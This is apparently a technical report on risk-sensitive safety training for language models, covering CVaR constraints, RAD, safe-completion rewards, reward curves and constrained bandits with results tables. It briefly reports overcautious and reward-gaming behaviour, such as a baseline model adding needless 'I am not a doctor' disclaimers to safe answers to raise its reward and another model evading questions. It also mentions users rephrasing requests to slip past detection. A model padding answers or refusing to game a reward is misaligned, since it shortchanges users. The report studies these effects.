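Policy B's costs have a standard deviation of about 6. If its average cost on 4,000 held-out prompts is 0.6, the upper bound is 0.72, and B passes a limit of 0.8. This result is correct, since B's true average is below 0.8. More data would only make the approval more certain, because the test is designed to check the average and not to detect that 1% of B's responses have a cost of 60.

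The guarantee is weakest where harm is rare, because it assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. Suppose the limit is 0.5, which B exceeds with an average cost of 0.6. With only 100 held-out prompts, there is a 37% chance that none of B's answers has a cost of 60, so every cost in the sample is zero. The bound is then zero and B passes, although the chance of wrongly approving it was supposed to be at most 10%. A larger sample solves this for B but not for rarer harm. If one response in 10,000 had a cost of 6,000, the average would again be 0.6, and a test with 4,000 prompts would miss the harm 67% of the time.

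Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume the costs are normally distributed, only that their range is known. It needs far more prompts for the same margin. For costs between 0 and 60, it adds a margin of about 1.02 with 4,000 prompts, and reducing the margin to 0.2 takes about 104,000 prompts.

Both versions of the guarantee also depend on the assumptions that the cost model's scores are correct and that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues warn that the second assumption can fail, for instance if users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

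In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the harm limit. Thirty trials without a failure are barely enough to suggest a true failure rate below 10%. Every candidate model also passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test rejects unsafe models. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, HC-RLHF met all five harm limits tested, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each limit was tested in only one run.

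HC-RLHF does discourage rare severe harm to some extent, but during training and as a side effect. The tighter training limit applies to

average cost + K · (standard deviation of the costs)

where K depends on how many responses each update uses. With 64 responses per update, 4,000 held-out prompts and the paper's settings, K is about 0.69. Policy B then counts as 4.7 and policy A as 1, so training prefers A. This penalty shrinks as the batches and the held-out set grow, because its purpose is to allow for sampling error.

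### Training on the worst cases

CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases, targets severe harm directly. It is awkward to train on because the worst 5% of responses change whenever the policy does. A standard formula gets round this by introducing a tail threshold t, a guess at the cost where the worst cases begin. For a worst fraction α,

CVaR = minimum over t of t + (1/α) · E[ max(c − t, 0) ]

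For policy B with an α of 5%, setting t to 0 gives an average excess over the threshold of 0.6, and dividing by 0.05 gives 12. With t at 10, the average excess is 0.5, so the total is 10 + 10, or 20. With t at −1, the total is −1 + 32, or 31. The minimum is 12, which is the average of the worst 5% of cases, and it occurs when t is the value where those cases begin. For any fixed t, the formula is an ordinary average over responses, so developers can adjust the threshold and the policy together in small steps.

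Chaudhary and colleagues' Risk-Averse RLHF uses a simpler procedure. The policy writes a batch of responses, a reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy using only the lowest-scoring ones. Starting training that way would give the policy almost no examples of success, so the algorithm starts with the whole batch and steadily shrinks the selection, for example from 100 responses to the worst 20.

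They tested it on three text completion tasks. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone in one, and comments or web text without toxicity in the other two. The table covers the prompts with the worst starting scores. Higher scores are better, and the three columns use different scales.

| Training | Film reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
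| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The film-review scores varied a lot between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. The risk-averse model was also slightly worse at predicting real positive reviews, with a perplexity of 47.4 compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF (lower is better). Training on a smaller worst fraction raised both the scores and the perplexity.

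The "worst cases" in this test are difficult prompts, and a better average on them doesn't show that a model gives fewer disastrous answers to ordinary prompts. Each task also had only one score, which measured tone. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment classifier gave this a high score, even though it fits poorly with the rest of the prompt.

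### A risk level set at use

Developers who train a policy for the worst 5% of outcomes can't later switch it to the worst 20%. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy that takes this fraction, α, as an input along with the prompt. An operator could then choose a small α for medical questions and a larger one for fiction.

During training, the algorithm draws a value of α for each prompt, and the policy generates several responses at that value. A small network predicts the tail threshold from the prompt and α, and the algorithm uses the threshold formula to update both the network and the policy. To make the policy respond to α, Liu and colleagues added five sets of adjustments to its attention layers, which relate words to one another, and used α to set the mix of the five. This worked better than stating the risk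 level in the prompt, and it added about 1% to the parameters of their smallest model.

They trained on fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested on the values in between. The table shows their results for a 70-million-parameter model on harmful requests. Each number is the average safety score over the worst fraction of cases, and higher is safer.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
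|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, trained for 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, trained for 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate Risk-Averse RLHF model for each fraction | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the four separate models. When a different language model judged safety, the separate models won 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons with the adjustable model.

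The table gives less support to the claim that developers need an adjustable model. On harmful requests, the strict policy, trained only for the worst 10% of cases, was nearly as safe as the adjustable model at every setting. Loosening the setting makes sense only if it improves the answers, and these scores measure only harm. The film-review task gives weak evidence of such an improvement. For the worst 80% of cases, the adjustable model scored 0.90 and the strict one 0.79, but the standard deviations were 0.20 and 0.25.

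The objective has a weakness too, because it computes CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. If every prompt has a 1% chance of an answer with a harm of 60, each prompt has a CVaR of 12 at the 5% level, and so does the average. But suppose 99 prompts in 100 are always safe and the hundredth always gets an answer with a harm of 60. The CVaR is then 60 for that prompt and 0 for the others, so the average is 0.6, the same as the ordinary mean. Real harm is often concentrated like this in a few kinds of request. Risk-Averse RLHF avoids the problem by ranking responses across the whole batch.

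Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted rule for choosing α. Work on energy systems often uses values between 10% and 1%, and the strictest value Liu and colleagues trained their models with was 10%. They also warn that someone could loosen the setting to get harmful answers. They recommend that developers of medical, legal and emergency systems restrict users to a tested range and log their choices.

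### Weighting the whole distribution of costs

CVaR gives every case in the worst fraction the same weight and ignores the rest. A *spectral risk measure* lets the weight rise gradually. It ranks responses from least to most harmful, multiplies the harm at each quantile q by a weight w(q), and averages the results. The weights must average 1 and never fall as harm rises. The coffee drinker in the opening section had this attitude, valuing every cup equally but caring more about the worse outcomes.

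The table applies several weightings to policy B. Policy A has a value of 1 under all of them.

| Rule | Weight at quantile q | Value for policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.6 |
| Linear | 2q | 1.19 |
| Power | 3q² | 1.78 |
| Exponential | 3 · exp(3q) / (exp(3) − 1) | 1.87 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 up to 90%, then 10 | 6 |
| 90% quantile | All on q = 0.9 | 0 |

B ranks below A even under the mild linear weighting. But B looks harmless under the 90% quantile, which is not a spectral risk measure because its weight falls back to zero above 90%.

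If a new policy's cost is no higher than the old policy's at any quantile, the new policy is at least as safe under all of these rules. Economists call this relation *first-order stochastic dominance*. Developers who could achieve it would not have to agree on a risk measure. Often, though, neither policy dominates the other. Policy B, for example, has a lower cost than policy A up to the 99% quantile but a higher cost above it.

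Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, built a training method on this idea and called it RAD, for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance. It compares the policy with its own starting point, the reference policy. At each quantile where the new policy is less costly, RAD measures the gap, multiplies it by w(q) and adds it to a total, which must reach a minimum κ:

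weighted average of max( reference cost at q − new cost at q, 0 ) ≥ κ

The algorithm samples responses from both policies and estimates each policy's cost quantiles. It smooths the comparison so that small changes in the policy have a measurable effect, and gives each response credit for every quantile that its cost does not exceed. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the minimum, as in Safe RLHF.

The formula counts improvements but doesn't subtract deteriorations. Suppose A is the reference policy, B is the new policy, κ is 0.5 and the weights are those of CVaR for the worst 10%. B's cost is 1 point lower than A's from the 90% to the 99% quantile, which contributes 0.9, so B satisfies the constraint. Yet the average cost in the worst 10% is 6 for B and only 1 for A. Before smoothing, reducing a cost that stays above the reference's also doesn't change the formula's value, so the constraint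 doesn't directly push training to improve the part of the distribution that got worse. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure improves by at least κ if no quantile has got worse. They add that such deteriorations typically approach zero as training proceeds, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

### Results for RAD

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, three times each. For comparison, they also trained it with Safe RLHF, using a limit chosen to require a similar improvement. The table shows the share of responses that the cost model classified as safe, and whether the reward model scored the answers as being as helpful as Safe RLHF's. The last column shows results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that none of the models had trained on. GPT-4o mini compared each version's answers to these prompts with Safe RLHF's and chose the less harmful.

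| Version | Safe responses | Helpfulness | HarmBench wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% | – | 11.5%, 20.4%, 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, CVaR for worst 10% | 97% | Lower | 28.6%, 46.5%, 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | Similar | 28.0%, 52.2%, 19.9% |
| RAD, power | 96% | Similar | 30.4%, 48.9%, 20.7% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | Similar | 24.7%, 49.7%, 25.5% |
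| RAD, linear | 94% | Lower | 34.2%, 37.0%, 28.9% |
| RAD, uniform | 92% | Similar | 38.0%, 22.2%, 39.8% |
| RAD, 90% quantile | 88% | Lower | 39.6%, 28.6%, 31.8% |

The Wang version uses another weighting that rises with cost. The 90% quantile version did worse than Safe RLHF on safe responses, and its results varied by about 10 percentage points between runs.

As its weighting would suggest, the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower average cost over its worst 10% of responses. It gave up some safety on responses that were already safe to improve the dangerous ones, and it also lost some helpfulness. The exponential and power versions seem better, since they reached 96% with no clear loss of helpfulness.

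Overoptimization may have inflated the 97% figure, because it comes from the cost model that RAD trained against. The figure is also only the share of responses on the safe side of zero, so it doesn't show how bad the remaining 3% are.

On HarmBench, which used new prompts and an independent judge, the advantage over Safe RLHF was much smaller. The CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons and lost 24.9%, with standard deviations of 7.8 and 6.6 points across runs. The exponential and power versions led more clearly, by 8 to 10 points. All the trained models beat the starting model by a wide margin, so most of the benefit came from limiting harm at all, and the choice of weighting added a little.

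RAD and Safe RLHF also use different reinforcement learning algorithms, which could explain part of the gap. The uniform version is a fairer comparison because it uses RAD's algorithm with equal weights, which is much like limiting the mean. It reached 92%, plus or minus 5 points, compared with 97% for CVaR.

### Choosing between a mean, a tail and a confidence limit

A good argument for keeping the mean is that a popular model answers millions of prompts, so its total harm is close to the average harm per answer multiplied by the number of answers. Over a million answers, policy A does a million units of harm and policy B about 600,000. If a harm scored 60 is sixty times as bad as one scored 1, a developer who chooses A to avoid B's rare severe harms accepts more total harm.

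The argument depends on how costs are scaled, and learned costs aren't scaled correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cost gap of 10 between two responses means raters would call one more harmful over 99.99% of the time, and a gap of 20 hardly changes that. Comparisons therefore contain almost no information about whether one response is ten times or ten thousand times worse than another. A rude joke and working instructions for a weapon may end up with costs a few points apart, and the mean cost will then understate the harm of the instructions. Giving more weight to the tail partly corrects for this.

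Tail limits are also useful when harms are linked. If one successful jailbreak spreads online, a failure that was rare in testing can become common within days, and the average harm measured in testing no longer reflects the harm users experience.

A limit on mean harm is adequate for frequent, minor harms that add up, such as mildly condescending answers, and it is the easiest to estimate. For rare, severe harms, developers need a limit on the tail, and the fraction of responses it covers has to match how rare the harm is. A harm with a severity of 60 that occurs once in 10,000 responses adds only 0.12 to the CVaR of the worst 5%. It adds 60 to the CVaR of the worst 0.01%, but a batch of 100 responses has only a 1% chance of containing an example, so training on ordinary samples would rarely include it. Developers have to seek out prompts that provoke severe harm, or label severity directly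 and give the worst classes a much larger penalty.

Average harm and tail harm are both estimated from a sample, so a confidence limit can be added to a constraint on either. It is most useful for the frequency of severe harm. If the true rate were one in 10,000, then 30,000 independent tests would find no severe harm only 5% of the time. A developer who runs 30,000 such tests without a failure can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, provided that the test prompts resemble real use and the judge detects the harm.

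### Strictness when zero harm is out of reach

Strict aversion to harm, taken literally, would mean permitting no harmful responses, as Dai and colleagues first required. A language model can't meet this standard because it gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, and so does the best policy under a KL penalty.

Judging policies by their worst possible response doesn't help either, because a careful policy and a careless one can both produce the same terrible answer and would then score the same. Giving every reduction in harm priority over any amount of helpfulness makes a model refuse nearly everything, because almost any useful answer carries some small risk.

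A workable way to be strict about harm is to set a limit that no gain in helpfulness can justify exceeding. With a fixed penalty on harm, a large enough reward always makes a harmful response worthwhile. With a limit, the penalty keeps rising until the policy complies, however much reward it has to give up. How much weight to give the worst cases is a separate decision. Safe RLHF has a firm limit but is risk-neutral about harm, while CVaR with a fixed penalty is risk-averse but still lets reward offset harm. A developer who wants to be strictly risk-averse needs a firm limit on harm in the worst cases.

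For the question about paracetamol, such a limit could require 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose. If the new model failed the test, the developer would keep the previous one. For the ghost story, it may be enough to limit average offensiveness and, as with paracetamol, how often answers contain anything dangerous. Developers would have to repeat the test after every round of training, because further training may make rare severe harms more frequent.

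## Combining a helpfulness score and a harm score into one reward

Even with a limit on harm, a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a single number for each response. Safe RLHF multiplies the harm score by a weight that changes during training and subtracts the result from the helpfulness score. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists several other methods in current use, the simplest being a sum with fixed weights. Each method implies an attitude to risk, even if its designers chose it for other reasons.

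Suppose a user asks how thieves steal modern cars, and developers score three possible answers for helpfulness and safety. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher safety score means less harm.

| Rule | Detailed answer | Overview | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, safety | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 1.0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness plus curved safety | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
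| Average minus variance between the scores | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The curve in the fourth row doubles any shortfall below a safety of 0.5 and flattens gains above it.

The average gives all three answers the same score. No change of weights ranks the overview above both of the others, because more weight on safety favours the refusal and more weight on helpfulness favours the detailed answer. *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for designing molecules with language models, avoids weighted sums because they can push a model to maximise one easy property while violating another.

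The other three rules all rank the overview first but differ on second place. The product and the variance penalty treat the two scores alike, so they rank the refusal below the detailed answer. The curve, which applies only to safety, ranks the refusal higher.

A weighted sum is risk-neutral about both scores, even when safety has by far the larger weight. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models to ask clarifying questions about risky requests, uses a sum in which safety is meant to dominate. Suppose safety is either 0 or 1 with a weight of 3, and helpfulness ranges from 0 to 1 with a weight of 1. No unsafe answer can then outscore a safe one. But a 10% chance of being unsafe lowers the expected reward by only 0.3, so training still favors taking that chance if it raises expected helpfulness by more than 0.3.

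### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on the product of the two scores. Its earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile this was. One of those models, o3, gave full instructions when a user asked in technical language how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

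Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's intent. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy has a safety of 1, a severe or definite violation has a safety of 0, and borderline violations fall in between. Helpfulness can be direct, meaning that the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, meaning that it explains a refusal well or suggests something safe. Without indirect helpfulness, a refusal would earn almost nothing, much like a violation.

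To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and sampled four responses to each. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 point and a response with safety advice 2.

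Human reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for illicit help, although Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were mostly minor.

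On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the GPT-5 answers that broke the policy were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to it.

None of these tests compared multiplying the two scores with combining them another way, so the gains could come from judging outputs, grading violations by severity or rewarding good refusals, all of which would also work if the scores were added. OpenAI has kept the general approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its main safety measure, and reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones.

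### The product is risk-neutral about safety

Multiplying helpfulness by safety gives a reward of 0 to any answer whose safety is certain to be 0, however helpful it is. But the product is lenient when safety is uncertain. If helpfulness is 0.9, an answer with a certain safety of 0.5 earns 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. An answer with an even chance of a safety of 0 or 1 earns either 0 or 0.9, which also averages 0.45.

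Suppose an overview is certainly safe and has a helpfulness of 0.6, while a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 but might be a severe violation. Multiplying helpfulness by the probability of no violation favours the detailed answer unless the chance of a violation is above one third. The lowest possible score is also zero, so instructions for a weapon score the same as any other definite violation.

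When helpfulness and safety both vary, the average reward is

E[ h · s ] = E[ h ] · E[ s ] + Cov( h, s )

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if helpfulness and safety tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Suppose a policy scores 0.9 on both half the time and 0.1 on both the other half. Both scores average 0.5, the covariance is 0.16 and the reward is 0.41. A second policy alternates between helpful, unsafe answers (0.9 and 0.1) and safe, unhelpful ones (0.1 and 0.9). It has the same averages, but its covariance is −0.16 and its reward is 0.09. The product therefore rewards a policy for being helpful and safe in the same answer, whereas a sum would give both policies the same reward.

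Covariance also matters when the uncertainty is about a single answer. Suppose the reward is helpfulness times safety, and a chemistry answer either contains a working procedure (helpfulness 0.9, safety 0) or is too vague to use (helpfulness 0.3, safety 1). If the two cases are equally likely, the average reward is 0.15. Two separate models that each return a correct mean would give 0.6 and 0.5, whose product is 0.30 because it leaves out the covariance of −0.15. Multiplying mean scores will therefore tend to overrate risky answers to dual-use questions, where the same detail often makes an answer both useful and dangerous.

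Taking the logarithm of the product makes the reward risk-averse. Answers with known scores keep the same ranking, because a larger product always has a larger logarithm. But at a helpfulness of 0.9, a safety score known to be 0.5 now gives a reward of −0.80, while an even chance of 0.1 or 0.9 gives −1.31 on average. C-MORAL's geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of the product, is risk-averse for the same reason.

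Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) used both forms in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow five safety policies written for different organisations, once with the plain product and once by matching differences in its logarithm. When their own safety model supplied the scores, the plain product gave more helpful models under all five policies, and the logarithm gave safer models under four. For a language-learning service, the product gave an average safety of 0.83 and a helpfulness of 4.71, compared with 0.99 and 3.99 for the logarithm. This fits the difference in risk attitude, but the two runs also used different training algorithms, which could have produced the same pattern.

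### A curve on the harmlessness score

Developers can instead keep the sum and bend one of its scores. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a good, such as bread, that is enormously valuable to someone who has none and adds almost nothing for someone who has plenty. Their Inada Reward Transformation replaces a score r with

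b · (r − θ) if r is at or below θ

[ (r − θ + 1)^(1 − g) − 1 ] / (1 − g) if r is above θ

and has three parameters. The threshold θ marks an acceptable score, the penalty factor b sets how much each point below it costs, and the curvature g sets how quickly further gains lose value. When g is 1, the second line becomes log(r − θ + 1). When θ and g are 0 and b is 1, the score doesn't change.

In their main experiment, they transformed the harmlessness score but not the helpfulness score. With a threshold of 0, a penalty factor of 2 and logarithmic curvature, an answer with a helpfulness of 3 and a harmlessness of −1 earns 3 − 2, or 1. An answer that scores 1 on both earns 1 + log(2), or 1.69. Both pairs of scores add up to 2, so a plain sum would treat the answers as equal.

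This rule is risk-neutral about helpfulness and risk-averse about harm. A coin toss between harmlessness scores of −2 and 2 has a mean of 0, but the transformed scores are −4 and 1.10, which average −1.45. A guaranteed score of about −0.73 has the same transformed value.

Below the threshold, though, the curve is a straight line. A certain harmlessness of −3 and a coin toss between −1 and −5 both average −6 after the transformation, so the rule penalizes a disaster no more than a proportionate number of ordinary violations. The Inada conditions would make the curve ever steeper as harmlessness falls, but the transformation doesn't preserve that property. A helpful enough answer can also offset any amount of harm, which a firm limit would prevent.

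Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the transformation on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with reward models trained on the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. They tried 24 combinations of the parameters and chose the one with the best average win rate on validation data. A larger Gemma model then compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The table shows results on test data with a threshold of 0, and the win rates exclude ties.

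| Penalty factor | Curvature | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (chosen) | Logarithmic | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| 3 | Logarithmic | 59% | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | None | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| 3 | None | 25% | 31% | 61% |

Counting ties, the chosen transformed model was more harmless than the baseline in about 34% of comparisons and less harmless in 11%. It also avoided some of the baseline's faults. For example, when a user asked about hot dog toppings, the baseline wished them a great day and added that it was not a doctor, while the transformed model suggested onions and garlic powder. A plain sum keeps rewarding additional harmlessness, so the baseline could raise its reward by adding disclaimers to answers that were already safe.

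With the penalty factor reduced to 1, the model began to evade questions. It tied with the baseline on harmlessness most of the time and won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties. Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that the penalty factor had a larger effect than the curvature.

The paper's other results make that hard to trust. Raising the penalty on harm to 3 without curvature produced a model that lost most harmlessness comparisons. Three other settings had a penalty factor of 1 and no curvature, so they only shifted every score by a constant, which can't change which policy is best. Their harmlessness win rates were 47%, 66% and 67%. Differences of 20 points can therefore arise without any change in risk attitude, and the chosen setting's 75% is only 8 points above the highest of these. The experiment shows the method can work, but it would take repeated training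 runs to show how much of the gain comes from the curve.

### A penalty on uneven scores

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, penalise answers whose scores differ from one another. Their method, developed at Apple, builds on GDPO, a variant of GRPO for several rewards. GDPO standardises each score separately within the group of responses, as GRPO does with a single reward, and then averages each response's standardised scores. RVPO replaces that average with a soft minimum:

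−(1/k) · log[ (1/M) · Σ exp(−k · Zⱼ) ]

Here Zⱼ is the response's standardised score on criterion j, M is the number of criteria and k is a positive number that developers choose. The formula matches the pessimistic reward that Hahami and colleagues derived, with 1/k in place of β, so it acts roughly as a penalty on variance. A larger k moves the combined reward from the average score towards the lowest.

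Suppose k is 2 and a response has standardised scores of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety. Its average is 0.5, but its soft minimum is −0.65. For a response that scores 0.5 on both, the average and the soft minimum are both 0.5. For the first response, a small improvement in safety raises the reward about 400 times as much as an equal improvement in helpfulness.

Hahami and colleagues average over the possible values of one score, whereas RVPO averages over criteria. The variance RVPO penalises exists even if every score is certain and the policy always gives the same answer, so the penalty is closer to what economists call inequality aversion than to risk aversion. The formula also makes training risk-averse about an uncertain score, mostly when that score is the low one. This applies to helpfulness as much as to safety, since a very safe, unhelpful answer gets the same −0.65 as the helpful,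 unsafe one.

Standardising the scores within a group of responses also removes the difference between a dangerous group and a safe one. Safety scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become the same standardised scores as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the least dangerous of three dangerous responses scores as well as the safest of three safe ones. Standardising undoes any earlier weighting, such as multiplying the safety scores by ten, so developers who want safety to count for more have to apply the weight afterwards.

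Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria that GPT-4o mini marked as met or not. They tested the models on the 5,000 questions in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and averaged the scores over five training runs. Each cell gives the score at the best checkpoint, then the score at the end of training.

| Rule | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
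|---|---|---|---|
| One overall grade from the judge | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |
| Average (GDPO) | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| Lowest score | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |

RVPO's main advantage was a smaller drop in performance late in training. At the best checkpoint, it was only slightly ahead of the strongest alternative here. For the 7-billion-parameter model, asking the judge for one overall grade worked about as well as RVPO. Montero and colleagues had chosen RVPO's schedule for k using HealthBench results from that model size, which may have inflated its results.

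In a second test, on calling software tools, RVPO models learned the required format sooner but ended up about as accurate as GDPO models. Neither test weighed helpfulness against harm. The medical criteria measured qualities such as accuracy and completeness. In single runs with 7-billion-parameter models, RVPO improved both but made communication somewhat worse.

A rule that gives extra weight to the lowest score does so even when that score is wrong. Montero and colleagues tested this by flipping the judge's marks at random half the time for the criterion on which the 3-billion-parameter model was weakest. Taking the lowest score gave that criterion 2.1 times the weight it would have under equal weighting, and RVPO gave it 1.2 times. They found no measurable damage to HealthBench scores, but they tested only random errors, and a policy could learn to exploit a judge that makes the same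 mistake every time.

### Averaging before or after the curve

Developers who score harm with an ensemble must decide whether to average its scores before or after applying a curve. Maura-Rivero and colleagues leave to future work how their transformation interacts with reward-model averaging, but one can show by arithmetic that the order changes the risk attitude.

Suppose two harmlessness models give a disputed answer scores of 2 and −2, and both give a settled answer a score of 0. The helpfulness scores are 2 for the disputed answer and 1 for the settled one. The curve from the Gemma experiment has a threshold of 0, a penalty factor of 2 and logarithmic curvature.

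| Order | Disputed answer | Settled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average, then curve | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Curve, then average | 2 − 1.45 = 0.55 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Averaging the models' harmlessness scores before applying the curve gives the disputed answer a score of 0, with no penalty for the disagreement, so training favours it. Applying the curve to each model's score before averaging keeps the aversion to model uncertainty, so training favours the settled answer. Likewise, if developers average several people's ratings before applying the curve, they remove any aversion to rater disagreement.

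Aversion to outcome spread remains in both cases, because training computes a reward for each response before averaging over responses. If half of a policy's answers have a harmlessness of 2 and half have −2, and both models agree on every score, the policy's harmlessness is worth −1.45 whichever order developers use.

For helpfulness, the reverse order is better: average the reward models' scores, then transform the result. Suppose developers want high-variance answers and square the helpfulness score. Two reward models give one answer scores of 2 and 8, and both give another answer 5.5. Squaring first gives the disputed answer 34 and the other 30.25, so training favours an answer that has a lower mean score and might be overrated. Averaging first gives them 25 and 30.25, so training favours the answer the models agree on. With averaging first, a policy that writes answers worth 2 and 8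 equally often still earns 34 on average, more than the 30.25 earned by one that always writes answers worth 5.5.

A developer who wants to seek risk in helpfulness but avoid it in harm can therefore average the helpfulness ensemble's scores before applying a convex curve, and apply a concave curve to each harmlessness score before averaging. Training then rewards variation in the quality of answers but not uncertainty in the helpfulness scores, and it penalizes both variation and uncertainty in harmlessness.

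## Exploring for reward inside a cautious safety limit

Optimism about helpfulness is hard to defend when the scores come from a fixed reward model, because nothing corrects an overrated response. It is much easier to defend when the learner sees the result of each choice before making the next. Theorists call this a *bandit* problem. In each round, the learner chooses an action, observes a noisy reward and, in the versions here, a noisy cost, and uses both to improve later choices.

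*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) makes the clearest theoretical case for treating uncertainty about rewards and costs differently. Its algorithm, the optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit (OPLB), assumes the best about uncertain rewards and the worst about uncertain costs. This difference applies only to model uncertainty. OPLB maximises average reward under a limit on average cost, so it is risk-neutral about the spread of outcomes for both reward and cost.

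### How the learner chooses

OPLB describes each action by d numerical features and assumes that average reward and average cost are weighted sums of those features. The learner knows the features but not the weights. In each round, it does the following:

1. It fits both sets of weights to the rewards and costs observed so far.
2. It computes a *confidence interval* around each estimate, a range that contains the true average with high probability. The interval is narrow for actions that resemble those it has already tried.
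3. It takes the top of the cost interval as the pessimistic cost, and permits only policies whose average pessimistic cost is within the limit.
4. It takes the top of the reward interval as the optimistic reward, and picks the permitted policy with the highest average.
5. It draws an action from that policy and records the reward and cost.

In a simpler version, the actions share no features. The width of each action's interval is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the learner has tried that action, so quadrupling the tries halves the width.

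The learner also needs a *safe action*, one it already knows has an average cost below the limit. Otherwise it would have to choose its first action without knowing whether that action was safe.

Suppose the cost limit is 0.5, and the safe action has a cost of 0.1 and a reward of 0.4. A new action has an estimated cost of 0.3, plus or minus 0.3, and an estimated reward of 0.5, plus or minus 0.3. Its pessimistic cost is 0.6, so the learner can't choose it every time, but it can mix the two actions. If it chooses the new action with probability q, the limit requires

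0.6 · q + 0.1 · (1 − q) ≤ 0.5

so q can be at most 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. As the learner gathers data, the cost interval narrows and the permitted share rises. If the estimate stays at 0.3, an interval of plus or minus 0.2 already allows the learner to choose the new action every time. At plus or minus 0.1, the pessimistic cost is 0.4, which leaves some room to spare.

The new action has an optimistic reward of 0.8, twice the safe action's, so the learner chooses it the full 80% of the time. A learner pessimistic about reward would value the new action at 0.2, choose the safe action every time and never find out whether that estimate was wrong. A learner optimistic about cost would treat the new action as free and always choose it, which would break the limit if the true cost were 0.6.

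### The price of caution

*Regret* is the total expected reward that a learner loses compared with the best policy that meets the true limit. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with high probability, OPLB's regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

d · √T / (τ − c₀)

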